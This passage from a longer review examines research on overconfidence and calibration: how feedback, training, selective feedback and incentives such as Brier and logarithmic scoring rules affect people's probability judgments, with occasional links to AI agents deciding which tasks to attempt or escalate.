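Discrimination is a term in the decomposition of the Brier score, and higher is better. Calibration feedback nearly halved overconfidence on the hard slides but did not improve discrimination. The art lecture improved discrimination, though the improvement was clear only on the hard slides, and it made students more overconfident on the easy ones.

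Adding the students' accuracy to their overconfidence gives their mean confidence. Before the feedback, students in the first group averaged 75% confidence on the hard slides and 77% on the easy ones, although their accuracy differed by 16 points. Feedback lowered their confidence to 69% and 72%. Confidence fell by about the same amount on both kinds of slide, but nearly all of the drop should have been on the hard ones.

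The art lecture also changed mean confidence by similar amounts on both kinds of slide, but it raised it, by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides, nearly as much as confidence, but by only 7 on the easy ones. Stone and Opel think the lecture made the rules for recognising each period sound more reliable than they were. The students knew they had learned something but had no way of finding out how much.

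The evidence that calibration feedback had an effect is weaker for the easy slides. Overconfidence also fell a little in the group that had neither feedback nor lecture, and the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.21). On the hard slides, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). The overshoot on the easy slides still left the students better calibrated, because they went from 4 points too high to 2 points too low. The same drop in confidence would have been harmful if they had started out well calibrated on those slides.

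We also can't tell whether the graph or the advice reduced overconfidence. After the feedback, students rarely answered 0% or 100%, which were the most common answers in the other two groups, and most of their probabilities lay between 30% and 70%. Stone and Opel attribute the fall in overconfidence mainly to this change. But the experimenter had told the students to avoid extremes, and they might have done so without seeing their own results.

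### Blanket warnings

Suppose a warning makes a judge lower every estimate by 10 points. If she was overconfident by 18 points on hard cases and 4 points on easy ones, she is now overconfident by 8 on the hard cases, which is better, but underconfident by 6 on the easy ones, which is worse. In general, lowering every estimate by d points brings her mean confidence closer to her accuracy only on kinds of cases where she was overconfident by more than d/2.

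Such a warning may not change which tasks an agent attempts, or it may make the agent decline too many. Suppose an agent gives itself an 85% chance on every task, but succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones. If half of its tasks are hard, it is overconfident by 20 points on average. When told this, it lowers every estimate to 65%. If its threshold for attempting a task is 50%, it still attempts everything, including the hard tasks, which lose money on average. If the threshold is 75%, it declines everything, including the easy tasks it should attempt. No threshold makes it attempt the easy tasks and decline the hard ones, because it gives them the same estimate. Even a record broken down by kind of task would help only if the agent could recognise which kind it was facing.

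A warning may also fail to lower confidence at all. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a research project by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, reviews the published experiments and concludes that personal feedback reduces overconfidence but simply warning people does not. Pulford and Colman describe one of these experiments, in which Fischhoff and Slovic asked people to tell drawings by Asian children from drawings by European children. Warning people that the task might be impossible reduced their overconfidence by only about 5%.

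People who learn about overconfidence can overcorrect. The follow-up with 500 questions also included eight experts on probability judgment, among them Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. All eight had read the research on overconfidence, and all were underconfident, by 7 points on average. Their calibration was no better than that of the untrained people. Nobody had measured their confidence before they read the research, so the underconfidence may have had another cause. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff recall that similar colleagues who knew nothing about calibration had been severely overconfident in an earlier study.

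The experts did adjust their confidence to difficulty better than the others, with a ratio of 0.60 against 0.37. The final report instead calls their lower confidence a technical correction and describes them as no more sensitive than untrained people to how much they knew. The original figures contradict this, because the difference between the ratios is far too large to attribute to chance. The figures don't show how the experts did it, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff write that they don't know how they did it themselves.

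### Training intelligence analysts

Training can lower people's confidence even when it was already too low. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities had more people and stated their confidence in each answer. They also gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities and were told to be 90% sure that each range contained the true figure. If only half of someone's ranges contain the true figure, the ranges are too narrow and the person is overconfident by 40 points.

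The course combined several methods. The analysts took six practice tests on general knowledge, and after each one they saw the right answers and how their actual score compared with the score they had expected. They learned to ask themselves whether they would rather bet on their answer or on a wheel whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. They were to lower their confidence if they preferred the wheel and raise it if they preferred their answer. They also practised assuming that their answer was wrong and explaining why.

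Averaged over both kinds of question, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. But Kelly and Mandel's averages imply that the final figure combines at least 14 points of overconfidence on the ranges with at least 12 points of underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. The analysts' ranges were far too narrow before the course and less so afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident to begin with, and the course made this worse.

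Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught analysts to be less confident rather than to judge their own reliability better. Analysts who had become better judges should have raised their confidence on the true-or-false questions. This may be because the course concentrated on overconfidence and told people to start with extremely wide ranges. The study had no group of analysts who took the tests without the course, so practice may also have contributed to the changes.

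The analysts who improved most on one kind of question were no more likely than others to improve on the other kind (the correlation was −0.06). Kelly and Mandel take this as further evidence that no general skill had improved. It is weaker evidence than the opposite changes, because if confidence fell generally, the analysts who became much less confident on one task should have tended to do so on the other, and there was no sign of that either. With only 20 questions of each kind, luck may have affected each person's score too much for either pattern to show. Something did carry over from the course, however, since the practice tests covered general knowledge and the analysts' ranges for city populations improved.

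### Learning how noisy each case is

People do sometimes learn from feedback which cases to doubt. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004) showed people series of past figures, some of which fluctuated much more than others. They asked for ranges for future values and the probability that each range would contain the true value. People were overconfident at first, but after feedback their calibration improved significantly on new series.

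Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that people achieved this mostly by learning to judge how noisy each series was, not by giving enormous ranges for every series. Noise is a helpful cue because people can see it in the figures and use it directly to judge how wide the range should be. The analysts had no comparable cue when they estimated the population of a city.

### Getting people to consult a better judge

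An agent's record is useful only if it affects what the agent does. In Sieck and Arkes's experiments on jurors' views of assisted suicide, people could click a button to see the prediction of a more accurate equation, which is the closest human parallel to escalation. If overconfidence kept them from clicking, convincing them of it should make them click more often.

In the first experiment, people who got outcome feedback, by learning the true opinions of 120 jurors, were about as overconfident on the next 60 as people who got none. Those with feedback clicked on 30% of jurors and those without clicked on 43%, a difference that could be chance.

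Learning the outcomes did change people's view of their overall record. At the end, Sieck and Arkes asked people how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received feedback estimated 49%, compared with 61% for those who hadn't. Yet the two groups' mean confidence in individual judgments was almost the same, at 76% and 77%. Sieck and Arkes suggest that when people look at a particular juror, such as a very religious man who doesn't drink, they find their own theory about him too compelling to think about their record.

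The second experiment added ordinary calibration feedback. After the first 120 jurors, the computer showed people bar graphs of their average confidence and their percentage of correct answers. One graph covered all the jurors, and the others separated the cases where people had agreed with the equation from those where they had disagreed. For each graph, people had to say whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The feedback did not reduce overconfidence or significantly increase the use of the equation. Sieck and Arkes suspect that some people dismissed the first set of jurors as unusually tricky, and that others refused to believe they were that bad.

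In their third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback harder to ignore. The 75 students first judged 60 jurors without being given the outcomes or the equation. About half of the students then saw a graph of their results and had to answer questions about it from memory. They entered their average confidence, their percentage of correct answers, whether they had been over- or underconfident, and how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They could go back to the graph, but the program would not continue until every answer was right.

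Students who had done this consulted the equation on 68% of the remaining jurors, compared with 48% for the other students. They were right more often (68% against 64%) and less overconfident (6 points against 10). Both groups' stated confidence was 74%, so the first group was less overconfident only because it was more accurate. Sieck and Arkes explain that students may have copied the confidence displayed with the equation's predictions, which was about 75% on average. When they tested the enhanced feedback on other students who did not have the equation, it reduced mean confidence from 75% to 71% and left accuracy about the same.

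Sieck and Arkes had told the students that the equation was right about 77% of the time, which was close to the students' own average confidence. Many of their judgments may therefore have been near the point where consulting the equation seemed worthwhile, which could explain why a drop of only 4 points in confidence changed their behaviour so much. In the contract experiment with language models, a modest fall in confidence likewise led some models to decline many contracts.

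The experiment can't show whether feedback makes people ask for help in the right cases. The equation was better than the students overall and took only a click to consult, so asking more often was a good idea almost regardless of when they asked. The students' confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones after the enhanced feedback. They also still overrated themselves when they disagreed with the equation, estimating that they were right 54% of the time, 34 points too high.

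The third experiment also doesn't prove that the feedback worked because people answered from memory. Unlike the second, it withheld outcomes and introduced the equation only after the feedback, and these changes may have mattered too. One procedure in the second experiment increased consultation without reducing overconfidence. After every 40 jurors, the computer asked some people whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. These people consulted it more often later on, though their stated confidence was no lower. Sieck and Arkes think the question may have led them to look at the equation more and get used to it.

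### Could noise explain the overconfidence?

Some researchers argue that much apparent overconfidence is a statistical artefact. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 60% chance of success and half have an 80% chance, and its estimates are randomly 10 points too high or too low. When it estimates 90%, the true chance is 80%, and when it estimates 50%, the true chance is 60%. It looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, and its ECE is 5 points. But its estimates and its success rate both average 70%, so it doesn't overrate itself overall.

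Stone and Opel reply that they measured overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, which is correctly zero in this example. But noise can affect that measure too. A student who has no idea which period a slide comes from might say 40% or 60% at random instead of 50%. Stone and Opel would count either answer as 60% confidence in one of the periods. She would be right half the time, so she would appear overconfident by 10 points. Some of the overconfidence on the hard slides may therefore have been noise.

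Noise can also exaggerate the difference in overconfidence between hard and easy questions. If researchers call a question hard because the people in their experiment got it wrong, some of the hard questions will be ones on which those people were just unlucky, and their confidence will look too high. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by sorting the questions in advance, and they still found a large difference. They note that it could nevertheless be a form of regression to the mean, if confidence varied less with difficulty than accuracy did.

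Noise does not explain the effects of feedback as easily. Stone and Opel assigned students to groups at random and showed them all the same slides, so noise should have affected every group equally unless the training changed it. Calibration feedback may have changed the noise by discouraging extreme answers, but the students' probabilities would still have become more realistic. Sieck and Arkes add that statistical corrections for noise usually leave some overconfidence, and that the corrections are only as good as the models behind them. They prefer to look at practical consequences. In their third experiment, feedback led students to consult the equation more and get more answers right, which would be hard to explain if the students' overconfidence had been only an artefact of noise.

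## How soon, how often and on which cases must feedback come?

In the experiments that varied how often people got feedback, a few results lowered their confidence about as much as many did. There is very little evidence about the effect of delay. The choice of cases can matter a great deal, because people who learn the results only of cases they accepted can become too cautious and stay that way.

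### A few results or many

In their second experiment, Niu and Harvey varied how often people got feedback. The 388 participants again forecast inflation for 20 countries. On the first ten, some got feedback after every country, some after every second country, some after every fifth, and some got none. Nobody got feedback on the last ten.

The feedback came in two forms. Some people saw the true figure and their own forecast for only the latest country, so those who got feedback after every fifth country saw just two outcomes. Others saw averages over all the countries since their last feedback. For example, someone might read that inflation in the last two countries averaged 2.32% and her forecasts averaged 2.84%, so she had overestimated by 0.52 points on average.

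Niu and Harvey found that people with feedback were about 4 points less overconfident than people without it, but found no sign that more feedback helped more. In their forecasts, people without feedback also overestimated inflation by a third more than people with it, and the amount of feedback again made no clear difference.

The total effect of feedback was only 4 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra feedback. Even that effect is less certain than it looks. Niu and Harvey first compared all four amounts of feedback, and the differences in overconfidence could have been chance (p = 0.087). They then compared feedback with no feedback and reported p = 0.007, but they used Scheffé's test, which can't give a significant result for a comparison of this kind when the overall comparison isn't significant.

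Niu and Harvey suggest that feedback taught people something about the task that they needed to hear only once or twice. This fits Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiments, where almost all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. It also fits what people seem to have learned about inflation, which is that most forecasts miss, because two or three results are enough to suggest this.

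People who saw averages were 5 points more overconfident than people who saw single results. Niu and Harvey assume that people expected the averages to improve their forecasts more than the averages actually did. Another possible explanation is that errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose inflation is 2% in two countries, and someone forecasts 1% for one and 3% for the other. Both forecasts miss, but her average forecast equals average inflation, so her feedback looks perfect. She can't learn from it how often she was close, which she needs to know to judge how confident to be.

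However, the 5-point difference is weak evidence against averages. Niu and Harvey compared two sets of four groups, but only two groups in the set with averages saw real ones. Each set included a group that got no feedback, and in the set with averages, another group got an "average" after every country, so it covered only a single result.

Experiments on movement suggest that people can learn more from less frequent feedback. Schmidt, Young, Swinnen and Shapiro (1989) told people about their errors in a positioning task either after every attempt or in summaries after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. People with less frequent feedback made larger errors during practice but smaller ones later, when nobody got feedback. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) found that people later did better if they had received feedback on a third or a half of their attempts rather than on all of them. Schmidt and Bjork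 (1992) argued that scarce feedback makes people put more effort into practice by making it harder.

In the inflation task, by contrast, people who had received little feedback did no better on the last ten countries than people who had received a lot. This may be because someone who learns that she moved her hand too far can correct her next attempt directly, and may come to rely on being told. A forecaster who has just seen one country's inflation can't correct her forecast for another country in the same way.

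### Waiting for the result

Frequency is how many judgments get feedback, and delay is how long people wait for it. Many experiments change both together. People who saw averages after every fifth country waited longer for feedback on the earlier countries in each group, but they also got feedback less often and in a different form. The summaries in the movement experiments have the same problem. None of the calibration experiments described so far changed only the delay, so they can't show how much delay matters.

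Delayed feedback may do harm because people forget how confident they were and, once they know an outcome, tend to believe they saw it coming (hindsight bias). A written record of each judgment and its stated confidence would prevent both problems, even if the results arrived months later.

Weather forecasters get quicker and clearer feedback than many other professionals. They state probabilities every day and find out the next day whether it rained, and they are known for being well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the forecasters studied by Murphy and Winkler (1977) had an average Brier score of 0.13 for next-day rain. Bridge players learn within minutes whether a contract has succeeded, and Keren (1987) found that expert players judged their chances well. But amateurs, who learn their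 results just as quickly, were overconfident. Quick results are therefore not enough for good calibration, at least for people with less practice.

Many doctors get poorer feedback. A doctor who treats a cough as pneumonia may never learn whether the diagnosis was right, because the patient recovers anyway or sees someone else next time. Having more information about a patient does not make up for this missing feedback. In an experiment by Oskamp (1965), psychologists who read more about a patient's life became more confident in their conclusions, but their accuracy did not increase as much.

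Russo and Schoemaker (1992) believed that timely feedback and accountability could gradually reduce overconfidence in almost all professions. McClelland and Bolger (1994) replied that the evidence for outcome feedback alone was not encouraging. Comparisons between professions can't settle this disagreement, because weather forecasters not only get faster feedback than doctors but also have computer models to consult and routinely express their judgments as numbers.

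Philip Tetlock's long survey of political experts, published in 2005, covers both short-term and long-term forecasts but doesn't isolate the effect of delayed feedback. According to Moore and colleagues, the experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by more than 20 points about long-term outcomes in their own fields, and by only about 3 points about short-term outcomes in other fields. The last two figures differ in field as well as time span. Distant events may also be harder to predict, which would raise overconfidence whatever the feedback.

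### Three years of forecasting world events

Moore and colleagues followed forecasters for three years, much longer than a laboratory experiment could, in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The 2,860 participants made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether a particular cardinal would be the next pope. Whenever a question closed, the organisers updated the forecasters' average Brier scores and leaderboard rankings.

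On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by only 2 points, although the organisers had chosen difficult questions. They were more overconfident when they felt certain. They assigned a probability of 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 16% of those were wrong.

Everyone in the tournament got feedback, so there is no comparison group to show whether it made them well calibrated. If feedback had been essential, calibration should have improved as results came in. But forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one.

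Moore and colleagues report in their results that calibration improved within each year, but write in their discussion that they found no evidence of this. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 2 points in the first month of the tournament (59.0% against 57.0%) and by only 0.3 points in the last month of the third year (76.4% against 76.1%). But the questions had also changed, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters had learned anything.

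The evidence for training is better, because the organisers assigned people to it at random. Before making any forecasts, the trained group took a one-hour online course that taught them to think in probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. It included a quiz in which they stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been. Among people who worked alone, trained forecasters were overconfident by 2.0 points and untrained ones by 4.3. Among those in teams, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8.

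The benefit of the course lasted the whole forecasting year. Moore and colleagues think the regular scores may have helped maintain it, but nobody took the course and then forecast without scores. We also can't tell whether the quiz or the teaching mattered more.

Even the people who worked alone without training were less overconfident than people in most laboratory studies, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with feedback. They were volunteers, a quarter of them had doctorates, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. They had to give a probability to every possible outcome, which makes it harder to overlook alternatives to the outcome one thinks most likely. They could also revise their forecasts as news came in.

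The tournament at least shows that people can be well calibrated without quick results, since its questions stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters could also learn the answers to questions they skipped, because world events are public, but someone who turns down a task usually cannot find out whether she would have succeeded.

### Results only for accepted cases

Selective feedback is feedback that people get only on the cases they accept. An employer sees how the applicants she hired perform, but not how the others would have performed. Language models also received selective feedback in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment.

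Suppose a judge gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure, so she accepts tasks that she thinks have a better than 50% chance of success. She faces 50 routine tasks, of which 80% would succeed, and 50 unusual ones, of which 60% would. She estimates the chances at 90% for routine tasks and 40% for unusual ones. She accepts the routine tasks, sees 40 of the 50 succeed and lowers her estimate to 80%. She declines the unusual tasks and gets no feedback on them, so her estimate stays at 40%. If she had accepted them, she would have had 30 successes and 20 failures, a gain of 10 points.

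Her record doesn't show the mistake, because she now expects 80% of her accepted tasks to succeed, and 80% do. She would have discovered the opposite mistake. If she had believed that unusual tasks had a 70% chance of success when the true chance was 40%, she would have accepted all 50, failed at 30 of them, and lowered her estimate below the threshold. Selective feedback can therefore correct overconfidence while leaving excessive caution in place.

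Bad luck can produce the same result in a judge who starts with no mistaken belief. Suppose she tries five unusual tasks and gives up on such tasks if fewer than half succeed. If the true success rate is 60%, she has a 32% chance of seeing two or fewer successes and never trying another. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

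Selective feedback can also make a judge look overconfident when she isn't. The agent from the discussion of noise, for example, has tasks with a 60% or an 80% chance of success, and its estimates are randomly 10 points too high or too low. If it accepts only tasks it rates above 60%, it declines the 60% tasks it rated at 50%. Its accepted tasks then have an average estimate of 77% and a success rate of 73%. If the agent responds by lowering all its estimates by 3 points, they will be right on average for the tasks it accepts, but even further below the truth for the ones it declines.

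### How people fill in the missing results

In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) tested how selective feedback affects people. Ghaffarzadegan's *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* describes the design. Sixty-four people saw descriptions of companies with four cues, such as the number of staff, and selected the companies they expected to make a profit. Half of the companies were profitable. One group of 32 saw 120 companies and learned the outcome for each. The other 32 saw 240 companies but learned the outcomes only for those they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

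People trained with full feedback selected 52% of these companies, close to the true share of profitable ones, while those trained with selective feedback selected only 33%. Elwin and colleagues attribute the difference to people filling in the results they don't see. When someone rejects a company, she assumes that it would have lost money and remembers it as a loss. Her memory then contains too many unprofitable companies, which makes her more reluctant to select the next company. A statistical model based on this idea predicted selection rates of 48% with full feedback and 34% with selective feedback.

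Yet Elwin and colleagues report that selective feedback did not impair performance. A calculation with the model Ghaffarzadegan uses shows how this is possible. Suppose half of all companies are profitable, and a judge gives each company a score based on her impression of it. The scores vary around an average of 1 for profitable companies and 0 for the rest, both with a standard deviation of 1. Her best rule is to select any company that scores above 0.5. She then selects half of the companies and judges 69% of all companies correctly. If she raises the cutoff to 1, she selects 33% and still judges 67% of all companies correctly.

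However, the mix of her errors has changed. She now rejects half of the profitable companies instead of 31%, and selects 16% of the unprofitable ones instead of 31%. If missing a good company does more harm than selecting a bad one, her caution makes her results worse even though her accuracy has hardly changed. A better judge would also lose more accuracy. If the profitable companies averaged 2 instead of 1, selecting only a third of all companies would reduce her accuracy from 84% to 79%.

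Ghaffarzadegan's simulation shows how the caution could build up. Each time people learn that they selected a bad company, the cutoff rises slightly, and each time they learn that they rejected a good one, it falls slightly. With full feedback, it settles near the best value. When feedback is selective and people assume every rejection was right, nothing lowers the cutoff, so it keeps rising until bad selections become rare. The simulation can reproduce the 33% selection rate if people assume that all or most of their rejections were right. But many combinations of skill and learning speed can produce that rate, so the match is only modest support for the explanation.

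Whether selective feedback made people more cautious depended on the share of good cases in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012). When 50% or 80% of cases were good, people with selective feedback accepted fewer than people with full feedback. When only 20% were good, both groups accepted about the same number, though people with selective feedback took longer to get there. This makes sense if people assume their rejections were right, because that is more often true when most cases are bad. After 300 practice cases, selective feedback had reduced performance only slightly, which is consistent with the calculation above.

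People can correct mistaken beliefs by accepting some cases in order to learn from them. In two experiments with a recruitment task, people who were trying to learn selected more applicants and corrected their mistaken beliefs about who would do well, while people who were trying to hire well selected few applicants and kept those beliefs.

The judge with the unusual tasks would risk little by running such a test. If she is right that each task has a 40% chance of success, she will lose 4 points on average by trying 20 of them. If the true chance is 60%, she will gain 4 points on average, and there is a 76% chance that more than half of the 20 will succeed and show her that the tasks are worth accepting. Handing the tasks to a colleague would be a poorer test, because the colleague's success would not prove that she could have done them herself.

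## Do rewards and penalties make people's probabilities more accurate?

Feedback shows people how accurate they have been but gives them no incentive to admit doubt. Payment can provide that incentive if it follows the right rule. In experiments, however, paying people for realistic confidence has helped only a little, and the prospect of winning money has often made them more confident in everything. Even a theoretically sound rule can lead people to misreport probabilities they know exactly.

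### Rules that reward honesty

Suppose a quiz pays $1 for each right answer and also asks contestants how sure they are. The money gives a contestant a reason to think harder about her answers, but she earns the same whether she says she is 60% or 99% sure, so she has no financial reason to report doubt.

Paying people based on their stated confidence can still reward them for misstating it. In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) asked people to predict whether they would recall each word on a list. People who predicted 100% earned 5 cents if they recalled the word and lost 5 cents if they forgot it. A prediction of 0% reversed these payments, 50% earned nothing, and the payments in between lay on a straight line. Someone with a 60% chance of recalling a word can expect to earn 0.2 cents by saying 60% and 1 cent by saying 100%. Under this rule, people can always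 expect to earn the most by rounding their belief to 0% or 100%.

The Brier score solves this problem by squaring the error. Let p be the probability the judge believes and q the one she reports. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so she expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero if she reports p and positive if she reports anything else, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty, which is what makes the score proper. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 for reporting 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 for reporting 0.6. The difference is 0.09, or 0.3 squared. Because the error is squared, small misreports add very little to the expected penalty, only 0.01 for a report that is off by 10 percentage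 points.

The logarithmic rule is proper too. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what happened. The expected penalty has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at q = p. The two rules differ most in the penalties they give for confident mistakes.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
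|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite |

If someone is 90% sure of an answer and turns out to be wrong, saying 99.9% instead would have increased her penalty only a little under the Brier score but tripled it under the logarithmic rule.

### More effort or different reports

Higher stakes can make people work harder at a task and can also change the confidence they report. Most of the evidence on effort concerns performance in general. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Introducing a small payment made a difference more often than raising it did.

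Money improved performance mostly on tasks where extra effort helps. In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, people who earned 10 cents per item, with a bonus for the top five, recalled an average of 12.0 of 28 accounting controls, compared with 9.8 for people paid a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the controls on a list, the averages were 16.3 with the incentives and 15.8 with the flat fee.

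Extra effort can also make predictions worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which of 20 students had won honours and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid people mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while people who earned 10 cents per case tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Camerer and Hogarth report a similar result for predictions of bond ratings. Higher stakes can therefore make people less willing to rely on a better judge, which is the opposite of what escalation requires.

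To study reported confidence separately, Lebreton and colleagues revealed the stake only after people had answered. The University of Amsterdam announced their experiments in *monetary incentives influence confidence judgements* (2018). In the first experiment, 24 people briefly saw two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. They then learned whether they could win €1, could lose €1 or had nothing at stake, and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

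The computer next drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was below the person's stated confidence, her result depended on whether her answer was right. If it was above, she played a lottery with that percentage chance of success. Suppose she was really 70% sure but said 90%, and the computer drew 80. She would keep her own 70% chance when she could have had an 80% lottery. If she said 55% and the computer drew 60, she would get a 60% lottery instead of her 70% chance. Here too, she does best by stating her true confidence.

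Both possible gains and possible losses made people's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people were about 4 points more confident when they could win a euro than when they could lose one, though they were equally accurate. They were overconfident on average, so possible gains made their calibration worse and possible losses made it better. The shift did not depend on how clear the difference between the patches was, so the threat of a loss reduced confidence on easy and hard choices alike.

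In a second experiment, with 21 people, Lebreton and colleagues compared this rule with paying only for right answers. Possible gains raised confidence under both rules, but discrimination improved only when people earned money for realistic confidence. Two further experiments, with stakes from 10 cents to €2, found no sign that larger stakes improved discrimination further.

Bröder and colleagues object that *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Hoven and colleagues) used the same task and did not find the improvement in discrimination. But pay in that study depended on right answers, and Lebreton and colleagues had also found no improvement when they paid people that way. The upward shift in confidence is the more robust result, though it seems to depend partly on whether people choose the answer themselves. *Monetary incentives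 bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice* (Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton, 2024) found a smaller shift when they had not.

In Bröder and colleagues' own experiments, with 128 and 129 people, paying for accurate predictions also raised confidence. Everyone earned money for recalling words, and about half could also earn money for accurately predicting their recall. The people paid for accuracy were overconfident by 14 points in the first experiment and 9 in the second, while the others were almost perfectly calibrated. Paying for accuracy improved discrimination in the first experiment but not clearly in the second. It also did not remove the known illusion that words in large print are much easier to remember.

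The straight-line payment could explain some of this overconfidence. Suppose a woman correctly believes that she has a 56% chance of recalling each word in one half of the list and a 20% chance for each word in the other. She will recall 38% of the words on average. To earn the most, she should say 100% for the first half and 0% for the second, which gives an average prediction of 50%. She would look overconfident by 12 percentage points even though her beliefs were correct. But possible gains also raised confidence in Lebreton and colleagues' study, whose payment rule doesn't have this flaw. Both teams suspect that the prospect of winning puts people in a good mood, which they mistake for a sign that they are right.

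### When people can see the payoffs

When people are paid in dollars according to their Brier score, those who dislike risk may report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, to avoid a large penalty. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead. People who want the best chance of winning should then report their true beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk.

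Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. A computer selected a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed people the chance of red, such as 8 in 10. They didn't have to estimate the chance, only report it. A report of q gave them a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. With a true chance of 80%, the payoffs were as follows:

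| Reported chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The experimenters told everyone that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. Among people who also saw the chances of the prize for each colour, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among people who didn't. Seeing the chances mainly increased reports that were too close to 50%. If the urn has an 80% chance of being red, reporting 70% instead adds 15 points to the chance of the prize if it is blue and takes away only 5 if it is red. This looks like an improvement to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely.

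A third group learned about the payoffs only from its results after each round. This feedback made people's reports less accurate, with false reports rising from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed that reports shifted towards the middle, but it used the original data, so it isn't independent evidence.

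Other comparisons of payment rules disagree. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no payment. But in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and a lottery method with simply asking people. They found that both paid methods took more mental effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, neither method made reports more accurate, and the binarized rule produced larger errors than simply asking. Their experiments, like Danz and colleagues', gave people the probabilities, so they show how payment distorts reports but can't show whether it improves people's judgment of their own accuracy.

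### Prizes for the winner and uneven penalties

Awarding a prize to the best forecaster can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper score creates. Suppose 100 people forecast five unrelated events, each with a true probability of 60%, and the lowest average Brier score wins. If they all report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 90% for every event, she wins whenever at least four of the events happen. Her chance of winning rises from 1% to 34%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33.

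Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They showed that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident.

How much people do this is less clear. Camerer and Hogarth noted in 1999 that hardly anyone had tested whether contests lead people to take more risks. The geopolitical tournament had a leaderboard, yet its forecasters were only slightly overconfident.

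Uneven penalties distort reports even without a rival. Suppose a builder has an 80% chance of finishing a job on time. Success would earn her firm $1,000 and failure would cost it $3,000, so the firm should accept jobs with more than a 75% chance of success, including this one. But her manager dislikes broken promises and triples her Brier penalty whenever a job fails. Her expected penalty is now

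p(1 − q)² + 3(1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p/(p + 3(1 − p)). With p = 0.8, her best report is 57%. The manager compares 57% with the threshold of 75% and turns down a profitable job. He has counted the cost of failure twice, once in the score and once in the threshold. He would do better to score her probabilities evenly and let the threshold take care of the costs.

A judge who predicts her own success can also make her predictions come true. Bröder and colleagues imagine someone who memorises six words from a list, ignores the rest, and predicts a 100% chance of recall for the six and 0% for the others. Her predictions would be perfect, but she would have learned almost nothing. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because such rules are based on the assumption that the judge can't influence the outcome. Bröder and colleagues therefore paid more for recalling words than for predicting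 recall, so that nobody could earn more by forgetting on purpose.

### Answering to an audience

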